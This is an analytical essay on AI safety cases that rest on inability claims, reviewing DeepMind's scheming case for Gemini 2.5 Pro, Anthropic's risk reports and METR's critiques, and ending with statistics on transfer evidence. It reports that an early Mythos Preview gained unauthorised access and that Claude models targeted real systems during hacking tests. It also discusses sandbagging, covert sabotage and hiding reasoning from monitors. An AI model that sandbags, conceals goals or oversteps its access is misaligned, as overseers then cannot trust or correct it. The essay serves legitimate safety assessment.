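Two of the reviewers each took one branch of the argument and asked what could make each step fail, then criticised each other's work. The resulting list has 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already acknowledged. A defeater identifies a place where the argument needs more evidence, another step or a narrower claim, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

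**The top claim was broader than the evidence.** The claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the tests and most of the text concern harm through scheming. Read literally, the claim also covers harm that needs no stealth, as in the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures. DeepMind did not define "severe", so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments to cover the rest.

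Because nobody had defined the system, the reviewers drew their own diagram of a deployed system with eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests mainly covered one component, the language model, but the others can supply what the model lacks. A prompt can give the model information about where it is and who is watching, and a scaffold can break a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless.

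DeepMind wrote a safety case that covered only "internal deployment" but did not say whether that meant deployment to its own staff or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

DeepMind acknowledged the possibility of sandbagging, but the reviewers found no measures to detect or prevent it. This is a particular problem in tests of situational awareness, because a model that understood it was being tested might fail on purpose, and DeepMind would count the failure as evidence that the model did not understand its situation.

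The reviewers list missing proof against sandbagging as one of the gaps, but nobody can currently provide such proof. A fairer standard would be to require thorough fine-tuning on the test tasks, which would catch many cases of sandbagging but perhaps not all.

**The period of validity was vague.** DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. They wanted a list of events that would reopen the case, such as a new model version, a jump in test scores or a wider deployment. Four months is a long time by recent standards, since Claude Mythos Preview went from failing the Cooling Tower range to completing it in about a month.

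The reviewers also questioned whether this was an inability case. DeepMind argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the stealthiest people because human oversight stops anyone less stealthy. That claim depends on how well people supervise the model, so it is partly a control argument. DeepMind offered little evidence that its staff would supervise a fast and prolific AI system as closely as they supervise a colleague.

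### Research examples and real decisions

DeepMind's best defense is that the reviewers may have held a research paper to the wrong standard. They applied the standards for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it to explore a method. The model card cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field.

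Goemans and colleagues defend their template similarly. They accept that some of its claims could be false, but value it because it makes disagreements explicit.

The review supports this defence. Because DeepMind had published its tests and its diagram, the reviewers could argue that nine awareness tests were much alike, or that a claim about scheming had become a claim about all severe harm. They would have had far less to criticise if DeepMind had only announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its safety tests. A developer that publishes an argument with 20 known weaknesses may look worse than one that publishes no argument, but it gives others a better chance to find out whether its system is safe.

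This defence excuses the case's weaknesses as a research example, but the case is still too weak to support a deployment. If DeepMind did rely on it to deploy the model, the objections apply in full.

### A robotics company tries to reuse the case

Whatever DeepMind intended, a company that buys access to a model might hope to rely on the developer's safety case, as a carmaker relies on the safety documents for a brake sensor. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, from August 2026, describes a trial of this idea. The paper's lead author had also led the review. Over 12 weeks, four people played the staff of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with humans. RobotCorp wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its robots' software.

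The team ran into three problems with DeepMind's case:

- DeepMind had made its claim for deployment inside Google, under Google's oversight. A customer gets the model but not the people who supervise it.
- The threshold for severe harm was far too high for RobotCorp, which could not accept a loss above $10 million or a single death.
- The argument still had unresolved defeaters.

RobotCorp first narrowed the planned use to the product development team. It then built a new safety case, aiming for a probability of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. For sabotage through the product code, it kept DeepMind's inability argument as one branch and added two others. The first relied on physical limits on the robots that no software could override. The second relied on checking code before it entered the product. Diverse tools would look for harmful changes, and two people would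 review anything relevant to safety.

The team listed 18 defeaters for the new case, and 11 of them concerned the inability branch. Many would have defeated a case that relied on inability alone, but they mattered less once the other branches could stop a harmful change. For example, if a model sandbags (hides its ability during a test), the inability claim may be false, but a tool that inspects the agent's code works the same way whatever the model scored. The team concluded that there was a strong argument for removing the inability branch.

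The team also withdrew an assumption inherited from DeepMind, that human oversight works as well on AI systems as on people. They had no measurement that could have shown it to be false, so it added nothing to the case. They replaced it with a testable claim about the share of planted harmful changes that the code checks would catch.

This was a role-playing exercise, and nobody had built the controls or collected evidence that they worked. The team also had not derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. By the end, RobotCorp was deciding only whether to pay for more work on the controls, not whether to deploy the agent. The exercise therefore compared an inability argument that had weak evidence with control arguments that had none yet. It shows that the control branches avoid some serious objections to the inability branch, but not that the controls would keep anyone safe.

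The authors think a genuine inability argument, one that assumes nothing about oversight, would be very useful to customers because it would hold wherever they put the model. But they doubt that anyone can still make such an argument for the most capable models. They recommend that developers instead publish test results tied to an exact configuration, together with the conditions that a customer has to meet.

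Somebody building an office agent on another company's model is in much the same position as RobotCorp. If the model is weak enough, the builder could combine the developer's published intrusion results with its own measurement of transfer from the office training. The builder would also have to watch for changes the developer makes to the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that developers of proprietary models may update them without notice, so the model behind the office agent might no longer be the one that was tested.

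## Inability claims in developers' risk reports

Developers also make inability claims about models already in use, usually as one part of a longer argument. Anthropic publishes these arguments in risk reports, which cover all of its models, including those available only to its staff. The series began in October 2025 with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be very low but not fully negligible.

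The February 2026 Risk Report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff were already using heavily as an agent to write code and generate data, sometimes with no human operator.

### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

The longest part of the February report concerns sabotage, in which a model misuses the access it has inside an organisation and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. It might falsify the results of safety research, for example. Anthropic makes four claims:

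1. Its training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited at reasoning out of sight and at carrying out long plans to do ambitious harm while people and programs monitor it.

Claims 1 and 2 are about disposition, and claims 3 and 4 are about ability. Claim 2 depends on claim 3, because a clean assessment is weak evidence if the model could have faked the result. Anthropic considers none of the first three sufficient alone to rule out dangerous goals. It uses claim 4 separately, to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

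### What Anthropic inferred from the training

Anthropic's case for claim 3 starts from ordinary mistakes that Opus 4.6 made in testing before release. The model sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had been given and accidentally deleted files. Many of these errors came in coding, where Anthropic had worked hard to make the model effective. The company argues that a model that makes such mistakes would also make mistakes while hiding a goal. It saw no plausible way for such a model to become reliable enough without extensive training aimed at reliability, and it says no such training took place.

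A rough calculation shows why reliability matters so much. Suppose a model gives itself away once in every 1,000 interactions, and monitors read a tenth of the interactions and recognise every slip they see. If the slips are independent:

chance of staying hidden over n interactions = (1 − 0.0001)^n

Anthropic's automatic monitoring covers at least a tenth of most employees' prompts in its coding tool. The model has a 37% chance of staying hidden over 10,000 interactions, and less than one chance in 20,000 over 100,000. This is a strong argument against a model that acts on a hidden goal all the time. It is much weaker against a model that misbehaves only in rare situations, and Anthropic accepts that its case there is weaker.

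The premise about training is harder to defend. It combines Distance, the claim that nobody trained the model to conceal things reliably, with Weak transfer, the claim that its other training would not have the same effect. But reliability may be one of the traits that transfer best. After Mehta and colleagues trained a model on office tasks, it tested its code far more often. A model that becomes more careful at coding could also become more careful at hiding things.

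Anthropic also says that it designed no part of the training to make Opus 4.6 better or worse at its sabotage tests or similar tasks. This makes the scores easier to trust, but it does not show that the model's sabotage skill stayed low. Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at secretly completing a side task when told to.

Other parts of the February argument depend on results and training carrying over widely. For example, to test whether the model hides information in its written reasoning, researchers replaced its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so the exact wording did not seem to contain a hidden code. Anthropic thought such a code should help more in mathematics than in most other subjects in the training, so it was optimistic that the result would hold elsewhere.

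The other example concerns a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research. Anthropic argues that reinforcement learning on varied coding and machine-learning tasks rewards a model for doing its best, and that this probably carries over somewhat to safety research, which the company does not directly train models to do. As evidence, it notes that scores on safety tasks have improved from model to model much as scores on other tasks have.

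These expectations can all be true. The inference from the mathematics result relies on mathematics being the subject where hidden codes were most likely to appear, not on training in one subject improving another. Safety research involves much the same programming as other machine-learning work, so it is plausibly closer to the training than concealment is.

But Anthropic gives no measure of the distance between skills that would let a reader predict which ones will carry over. Concealment may not be very far from coding, because an agent that hides a flaw in a program has to know what reviewers look for, and it can learn that from finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic's expectations also suit the company, since it expects transfer to be narrow where it would be dangerous and wide where it would be reassuring.

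Anthropic hedges both expectations. It rates the transfer to safety research as only a weak mitigating factor, calls the evidence from the model's mistakes indirect, and says it has no direct evidence that the model's ordinary output is free of hidden codes. The most defensible reading is that ordinary training may teach some skill at concealment, but had not taught Opus 4.6 enough to avoid detection through extensive monitored work. On that reading, most of the evidence comes from the observed mistakes, and the absence of special training adds little.

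In February, Anthropic wrote that it did not directly reward its models during training for reasoning that looked a particular way. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given the programs that assign rewards access to the model's private reasoning. If rewards depend on that reasoning, a model can learn to write reasoning that scores well.

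The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning attempts, in computer use, office-related tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected the training of Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much it changed the models' reasoning. A paraphrasing test on mathematics problems was poorly suited to detecting a change that came from training on office tasks. Anthropic's account of the training was wrong, and outsiders already had trouble checking what a model's training contained.

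**Lightly fine-tuned models.** The February report also contains an argument close to the modest version of the weak-transfer argument. Claude Gov is a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic lightly fine-tuned to refuse less often in classified government work. The company expected evidence about its abilities to be similar to the evidence for the original model, and ran only a short assessment of its behaviour.

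That assessment found little or no change in deception or sabotage, but Claude Gov cooperated with misuse much more often than the original. In some cases this went beyond what Anthropic had intended, perhaps because the tendency to refuse less had generalised. Such a change in disposition is consistent with experiments on narrow fine-tuning. The assumption about abilities is reasonable after such light training, though the short assessment did not test it.

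Anthropic's rules are stricter about dispositions than about abilities. Anthropic expects nearly every newly fine-tuned model in wide use to need at least part of its alignment assessment repeated. The exception is a small patch that uses less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and gives no reason to expect a change in behaviour. By that standard, an office agent built on Opus 4.6 would normally need an alignment reassessment even if its hacking skill had not changed.

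### A survey of 16 employees

The February report also covers the risk that AI could automate research and development quickly enough to upset the balance of power between countries or escape human control. Anthropic rated this risk very low because it believed Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating such work.

Most of its automated tests could no longer support that belief. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set of AI research tests. On another set, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that Anthropic had chosen as equivalent to an entry-level researcher. An experimental scaffold also more than doubled the model's best kernel speedup, which suggested that better tools could bring out more ability.

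Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and reported that none thought so. Staff said that the model could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and did not understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. But the median respondent estimated that the model doubled their productivity. Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone" and thought that near-future models would very probably cross the threshold.

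METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, found serious problems with this evidence. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". So if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16.

Five of the 16 employees had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. The correct count was 15 employees who put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one who gave no direct answer.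 This is some evidence that the model probably couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, but very little evidence that the risk was very low.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. In the introduction, the company told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the dangerous ability in or out, and it put the key question under a heading about abilities it did not expect to see within three months. METR saw no sign that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had read only summaries of them. After running its own randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

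METR also raised two objections to the argument itself. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in every other field. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument that dangerous automation would come to AI research before biology or cybersecurity. The argument from weak transfer has the same gap when a developer assumes that an untested domain will behave like the tested ones. METR's second objection was that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

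METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this conclusion largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The record of public use could later confirm Anthropic's decision to release the model, but it did not exist when the company had to decide.

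The same pattern appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a separate version of the sabotage argument published in February. METR agreed with the overall rating, again partly because several weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. But it was uncertain about claim 3. It agreed with claim 4 but found significant problems with the reasoning, and thought Anthropic had given very little evidence of an upper limit on the model's autonomous abilities. METR found few falsifiable predictions about long tasks and no strong attempt to use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to bring out the model's skill at concealment.

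These reviews were less independent than an ideal outside audit. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review of its research section, although it made no redactions. Companies could not veto publication of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks from several developers' internal use of AI.

### The policy change and Mythos Preview

The survey mattered because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. The version then in force required the company to write an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company did not have to write the case if it could rule out this ability.

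On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage report anyway, as it had promised to do for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said this was to avoid relying on subjective judgements of ability to decide whether it had complied with the policy.

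Version 3.0 of the policy followed on 24 February and made risk reports a regular requirement. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry allow a developer to rely heavily on the limits of its models' abilities in its first argument about sabotage. As these limits become harder to show, the developer would probably need to combine restricted access, monitoring, tests of ability and evidence about dispositions. Clymer and colleagues expected other arguments to replace inability arguments in a similar order.

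Anthropic had struggled for some time to measure its safety margin. An early version of its policy mentioned a sixfold buffer for growth in the scale of its models. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. When it assessed Opus 4.6 in 2026, it still called the margin to the research threshold unclear.

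However, Anthropic does state in the February report when its argument should stop applying, which DeepMind's reviewers had wanted from the scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists several events that would put the argument in doubt, including a gain in reasoning equal to three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, at least five times as much reinforcement learning, and a relevant deployment that fewer than 25 technical staff can see into. These conditions are fairly easy to check, and a new model soon made a new assessment necessary.

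That model was Mythos Preview, which could write exploits far better than any earlier Claude model. In its April update, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task that its sabotage scenarios required, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The company therefore stopped relying on most limits to the model's abilities. The ones it kept concerned whether the model could act covertly and succeed without practice. It now organised the argument around two questions:

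risk of harm = chance that the model attempts it × chance that the attempt succeeds

Evidence about disposition goes into the first term, and monitoring, security and the remaining limits on ability go into the second. A model that can do all the required tasks can therefore still get a low overall rating, but that rating now depends on whether the monitoring works and whether the developer has judged the model's disposition correctly.

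The April update also relied on the assumption that dispositions spread widely. An early version of Mythos Preview had sometimes behaved recklessly in internal use, for example by gaining unauthorised access. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how much risk the model posed when staff first received it. It attributed the behaviour mainly to unintended generalisation from training, which it would not expect to see directly in the training data.

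To correct this, Anthropic added tasks that penalised such behaviour. It deliberately made them unlike both its tests and the real deployments where the problems had appeared, so any improvement in real use would have to come from generalisation. The company was probably right not to train on its own tests, but this meant relying on good behaviour to carry over much as bad behaviour had.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think the errors posed a significant risk with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be inadequate for more capable ones.

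### The higher rating in August

The rating was still "very low" in late June, when Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which had mistakenly said "low". (A system card is the document on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes at release.) Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts four incidents, disclosed later, in which Claude models targeted real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic reported three of them on 30 July, and the AI Security Institute reported the fourth on 4 August.

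In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives an unusual reason for the higher rating. The company thought its arguments probably still supported a lower one, but the incidents had made it less certain. Raising the rating was sensible, because an argument can look sound at every step and still leave something out, and an incident that the argument gave no reason to expect is evidence that it has. A developer that waited to find the faulty premise before changing its rating would often act too late.

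### The claims that remained in September

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. The Anthropic system card takes these positions on what the model can do:

| Ability | Anthropic's position | Other protection or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Treats the model as having it | Filters on requests, access controls, protection against theft |
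| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Ruled out, with some uncertainty | Tighter restrictions on sensitive biology |
| Replacing AI researchers or dramatically speeding up AI research | Ruled out, with less confidence than before | Internal measures of progress, testing by METR |
| Running cyber operations entirely alone, with new forms of attack | Not reached, but closer | Filters and restricted access |
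| Acting covertly against oversight | Unlikely to be strong | Monitoring and alignment assessments |

Anthropic no longer tries to prove inability for known weapons. The company finds it hard to be fully confident whether the model passes the threshold, so it assumes the model does and applies the matching safeguards. This follows the usual burden of proof in a safety case.

The claim about new weapons is still an inability claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Specialists found the model weak at original ideas and strategic judgement, and none rated it equal to a world-leading expert. But in an exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease, non-specialist biologists using the model nearly matched the specialists, and their strongest team outscored one specialist team. Better prompts and scaffolds also reduced some of the model's weaknesses, though not its lack of original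 ideas. Anthropic applied extra restrictions even though it had concluded the model fell short of the threshold.

Anthropic's inability claim about AI research has become easier to satisfy. The February survey was about whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. By September, the threshold was a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. These conditions are closer to the harms that Anthropic fears, and the second addresses METR's point about partial automation. But a model could meet the old standard and still count as incapable under the new one, so the two rulings are not the same claim about successive models.

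The evidence has improved since the survey. In CoBench, an internal test, a model is given an old snapshot of Anthropic's code, messages and records and must find the cause of a real problem that engineers solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so a high score could count against its claim of inability. Its main evidence is still its staff's experience of using the model daily.

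METR also tested Mythos 5.1 for ten working days. The model was especially strong on tasks with clear and frequent feedback, but below expert level on those that needed the most judgement. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers. The August report rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because models had reached the top of its most concrete tests and there were early signs of possible acceleration.

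OpenAI sought more demanding evidence for its 2025 decision about gpt-oss by trying to train the dangerous abilities into the model, and it concluded that the model still fell short of the "High" level. In its April update, Anthropic didn't fine-tune the model to bring out its abilities on most tests of covert action. On one of them, it tried improved prompts and a version of the model trained to refuse less, but it acknowledged that it couldn't rule out every form of sandbagging. Google DeepMind went further than either company by making inability the main argument of its scheming case, but the case's reviewers thought the evidence about deployment was weak.

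In cybersecurity, Anthropic makes separate claims about the model and the product. It says that Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, has the strongest hacking skills of any model it has released. When filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as dangerous, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it on most interfaces. The filters triggered consistently in all the hacking tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. This claim about what the deployed agent can do is true only while the filters work, and it would not hold for somebody who stole the weights.

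The claim about covert action has also come to depend on safeguards. Mythos 5.1 showed somewhat more ability to act covertly than earlier models, but Anthropic judged its overall claim to be about as strong as before, partly because a more capable model now did the monitoring. The claim is therefore partly a control argument, like DeepMind's scheming case. In February, Anthropic said that for outside customers it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond ordinary channels for reporting problems. A company that builds an office agent on one of these models can't assume it has the oversight that the developer's claim depends on.

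## How much weak transfer should count in a safety decision

A company that builds an office agent on another developer's model has to judge the agent's safety from mixed evidence. It might have a study showing that office training barely improved other skills, the developer's published claims, and results from a few hacking tests of its own. How much each should count depends on how well it distinguishes an agent that can break into a network from one that can't.

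### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a finding would be in the two cases:

likelihood ratio = probability of the finding if the agent is unable ÷ probability of the finding if the agent is able

A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally probable whether the safety claim is true or false, so it is not evidence for or against the claim. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends several measures for weighing evidence in safety cases, including the logarithm of this ratio. Calculating it requires assessors to consider how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false.

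The ratio multiplies the odds:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Suppose the company is 90% sure that its agent can't break into a network, which is odds of 9 to 1. A study then finds weak transfer. If that result is 80% likely when the agent can't break in and 50% likely when it can, the likelihood ratio is 1.6. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 raises them to 14.4 to 1, or about 93.5%.

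A direct intrusion test with good elicitation and fine-tuning is much more informative. Suppose an unable agent fails it 95% of the time and an able one only 10% of the time. Each row below starts from 90%, and all the numbers are invented:

| Finding | Probability if unable | Probability if able | Ratio | Probability that the agent is unable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak transfer | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 93.5% |
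| Strong transfer | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 78.3% |
| Failure in the direct test | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 98.8% |

On these numbers, it would take about five independent findings of weak transfer to match one failure in the direct test.

An agent that can break into a network can easily show weak transfer, because it may have had that ability before the office training began. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 agents, 100 can break into a network. Fifty of those could do it before the training, and the other 50 learned from office work. The first 50 are no more likely to show strong transfer than agents that can't break in, so 40 of them (80%) show weak transfer. The study misses the gain in 10 of the other 50, so those 10 also show weak transfer. In total, 50 of the 100 capable agents show weak transfer, which is the 50% in the table.

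Even a perfect transfer study, one that caught every agent in the second group, would miss the 40 in the first. The probability of inability would then be 94.7%, still well below the direct test's figure.

The 93.5% is also high mostly because the company started at 90%. If it had started at 50%, weak transfer would have raised the probability only to 61.5%, and failure in the direct test would have raised it to 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate confidence in a claim from how much a piece of evidence supports it.

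The starting figure needs evidence of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of airliner software, which must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, so engineers also rely on their confidence in how the software was designed and checked. For the office agent, the starting figure would have to come mainly from intrusion tests of the underlying model.

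Whether a change from 90% to 93.5% matters depends on the decision. Suppose the direct test costs $50,000 and catches 90% of able agents, and ignore false alarms. Before the transfer study, the test pays for itself if deploying an able agent would cause more than about $560,000 of harm on average. After the study, that threshold rises to about $860,000. If the average harm would be $10 million, the company should run the test either way.

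### When findings share a weakness

If two findings are independent, a reviewer can multiply their ratios. Weak transfer and a failed direct test would together have a ratio of 15.2, which would raise the starting probability from 90% to 99.3%.

But both findings might have the same cause. Suppose the able agents that fail the direct test do so because they can't use its scaffold properly. If the transfer study used the same scaffold, it would probably miss their gains too, so weak transfer might be 80% likely among them instead of 50%. It is also 80% likely among unable agents, so weak transfer adds no evidence and the probability stays at 98.8%.

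Bloomfield and Rushby give a general rule for choosing further evidence. A second finding helps most if it would be unlikely given the first finding alone but likely if the claim were also true. A program that has passed many tests will probably pass more, so they suggest adding a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code without running it. Similarly, a company whose agent has failed one set of hacking challenges would learn more from inspecting the training record than from running another set with the same scaffold.

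Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how much combined confidence depends on whether the sources of evidence are independent. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and code analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that they are independent enough, the calculation gives 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the method is cautious. If two findings each give 49% confidence, the combined confidence could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap.

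Another example, also with invented numbers, concerns the test oracle, which decides whether a program's output is correct. With a poor oracle, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time. Requiring a specification that is easy to test improves the oracle and cuts this to 13%. In a hacking test, the oracle is the program that scores each attempt. If it recognises only one way of breaking in, it will miss the others even if the company runs a thousand more tasks.

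The seven premises of the argument from weak transfer combine differently because they all have to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a small part of the hacking template that also had seven components. They calculated that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. They thought this would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future.

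Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this kind of multiplication for general use, because it gives very low confidence for almost any large argument. They still consider it correct when each step depends on the ones before it. They also think a safety case must be logically sound before anyone calculates its probability, so a high figure can't make up for a missing premise.

Many safety engineers distrust such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one positively. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that weighing the evidence made the reviewers examine it from different angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. The reviewers gave no numbers, partly because the case's tests overlapped.

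The company should therefore not report 93.5% in its safety case as if it were a measured value. The calculation is more useful for comparing evidence, because it shows that a study of weak transfer is a poor substitute for a direct test unless an able agent would very rarely show weak transfer.

### Why domains are the sample

A transfer study can seem much larger than it is. Suppose the company tests its agent on 1,000 tasks in each of five outside domains and finds no strong transfer. With 5,000 tasks, it can measure the gains in those five domains precisely. But the company wants to know how often office training transfers strongly to a domain it hasn't tested, and for that it has only five observations, too few to tell it much about a sixth domain.

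Medical researchers have a formula for small trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the highest rate that is compatible with seeing no cases among n patients. At 95% confidence, it is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If five independent domains show no strong transfer from office training, the 95% upper bound on the share of all domains with strong transfer is about 45%. At that share, a random sample of five would still include none of them about 5% of the time. Twenty domains without strong transfer would lower the bound only to 14%.

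Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from a small trial that a treatment is harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. In a transfer study, this includes asking whether an unfamiliar interface could have hidden gains.

Published studies provide less reassurance than this, because the five-environment experiment found some large gains. Its environments were also not fully independent. A company that counts shopping and trivia as separate domains, when both use a search box, will make its sample look larger than it is.

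The bound also applies only if the dangerous domain resembles the ones in the sample. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American aircraft in the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald advised adding armour to the engines, even though planes returning from combat had fewer bullet holes per square foot there (1.11) than in the fuselage (1.73). Planes with heavy engine damage had not returned, so they were missing from the data. Transfer studies are similarly selective, because they mostly cover domains where failure is harmless and a program can score the result. Intrusion into a real company's network meets neither condition.

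### Designing a stronger transfer test

The company can learn more from a transfer study by choosing outside domains where strong transfer is most likely. For the office agent, these are tasks that overlap with both office work and intrusion, such as debugging an unfamiliar program or administering a server. If office work had taught the agent to break into networks, it would probably have improved at these tasks too. A small gain on them is therefore better evidence that it didn't learn intrusion than a small gain in household chores.

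The apparent similarity of two tasks does not reliably predict transfer, so the company should also draw some domains at random from a list written in advance. Somebody outside the product team should choose the nearby domains, and everyone should agree on what counts as strong transfer before seeing the results.

The report should give the gain in every domain and highlight the largest, since a small average can hide a large gain in one domain. The company should also repeat the office training several times, because it can't tell from a single run whether a gain of 8 points is typical or due to chance.

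The most important addition is a direct test of intrusion, the dangerous domain, before and after the office training. This measures the starting level, the transfer and the final level for intrusion, so the company doesn't have to assume that the shopping results also hold there. The other domains are still useful because they help explain a change in the intrusion score. If the debugging score rose by a similar amount, better general working habits may be responsible, and further office training could raise both scores again.

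Finally, the company should fine-tune both the agent and the underlying model on real break-ins to estimate and compare an upper bound for each. Suppose the underlying model needs 5,000 examples to reach the dangerous level and the office agent needs only 500. Office training would then have cut the number of examples needed by a factor of ten, but an ordinary transfer study would miss this because the two could have identical scores before this fine-tuning.

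### Limiting the claim

Even a well-designed study can't support the claim that an agent is harmless everywhere. Makers of automated vehicles avoid claims this broad by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend a vehicle to drive itself, such as on motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. The safety case then has to cover only those conditions.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes the same approach for general AI systems. It notes that most algorithm audits examine general properties and ignore the conditions of use. Vehicle engineers have no standard way to assess a generic vehicle for every purpose, and the paper argues that AI assessors likewise needn't start by evaluating a general model on every conceivable task.

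Other proposals apply the idea to agents. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an operational envelope that includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about and the rules it must always follow. A certificate ties one version of the agent to its test evidence. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a system that leaves its operational design domain loses every guarantee that depends on that domain. The paper's example is a robot that could physically cross a crowded hospital corridor, though hospital rules forbid it at certain hours.

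The office agent's developer might make this claim:

> Version 3.1 of the agent can edit the accounts spreadsheets and fill in forms on two supplier websites. It has no command line and no memory between tasks. In this configuration, it cannot access any machine or account it has no login for.

A tester can reproduce this configuration and try to refute the claim. The claim doesn't cover mistakes in the spreadsheets or what the underlying model could do with a command line, so the safety case would have to address those risks separately.

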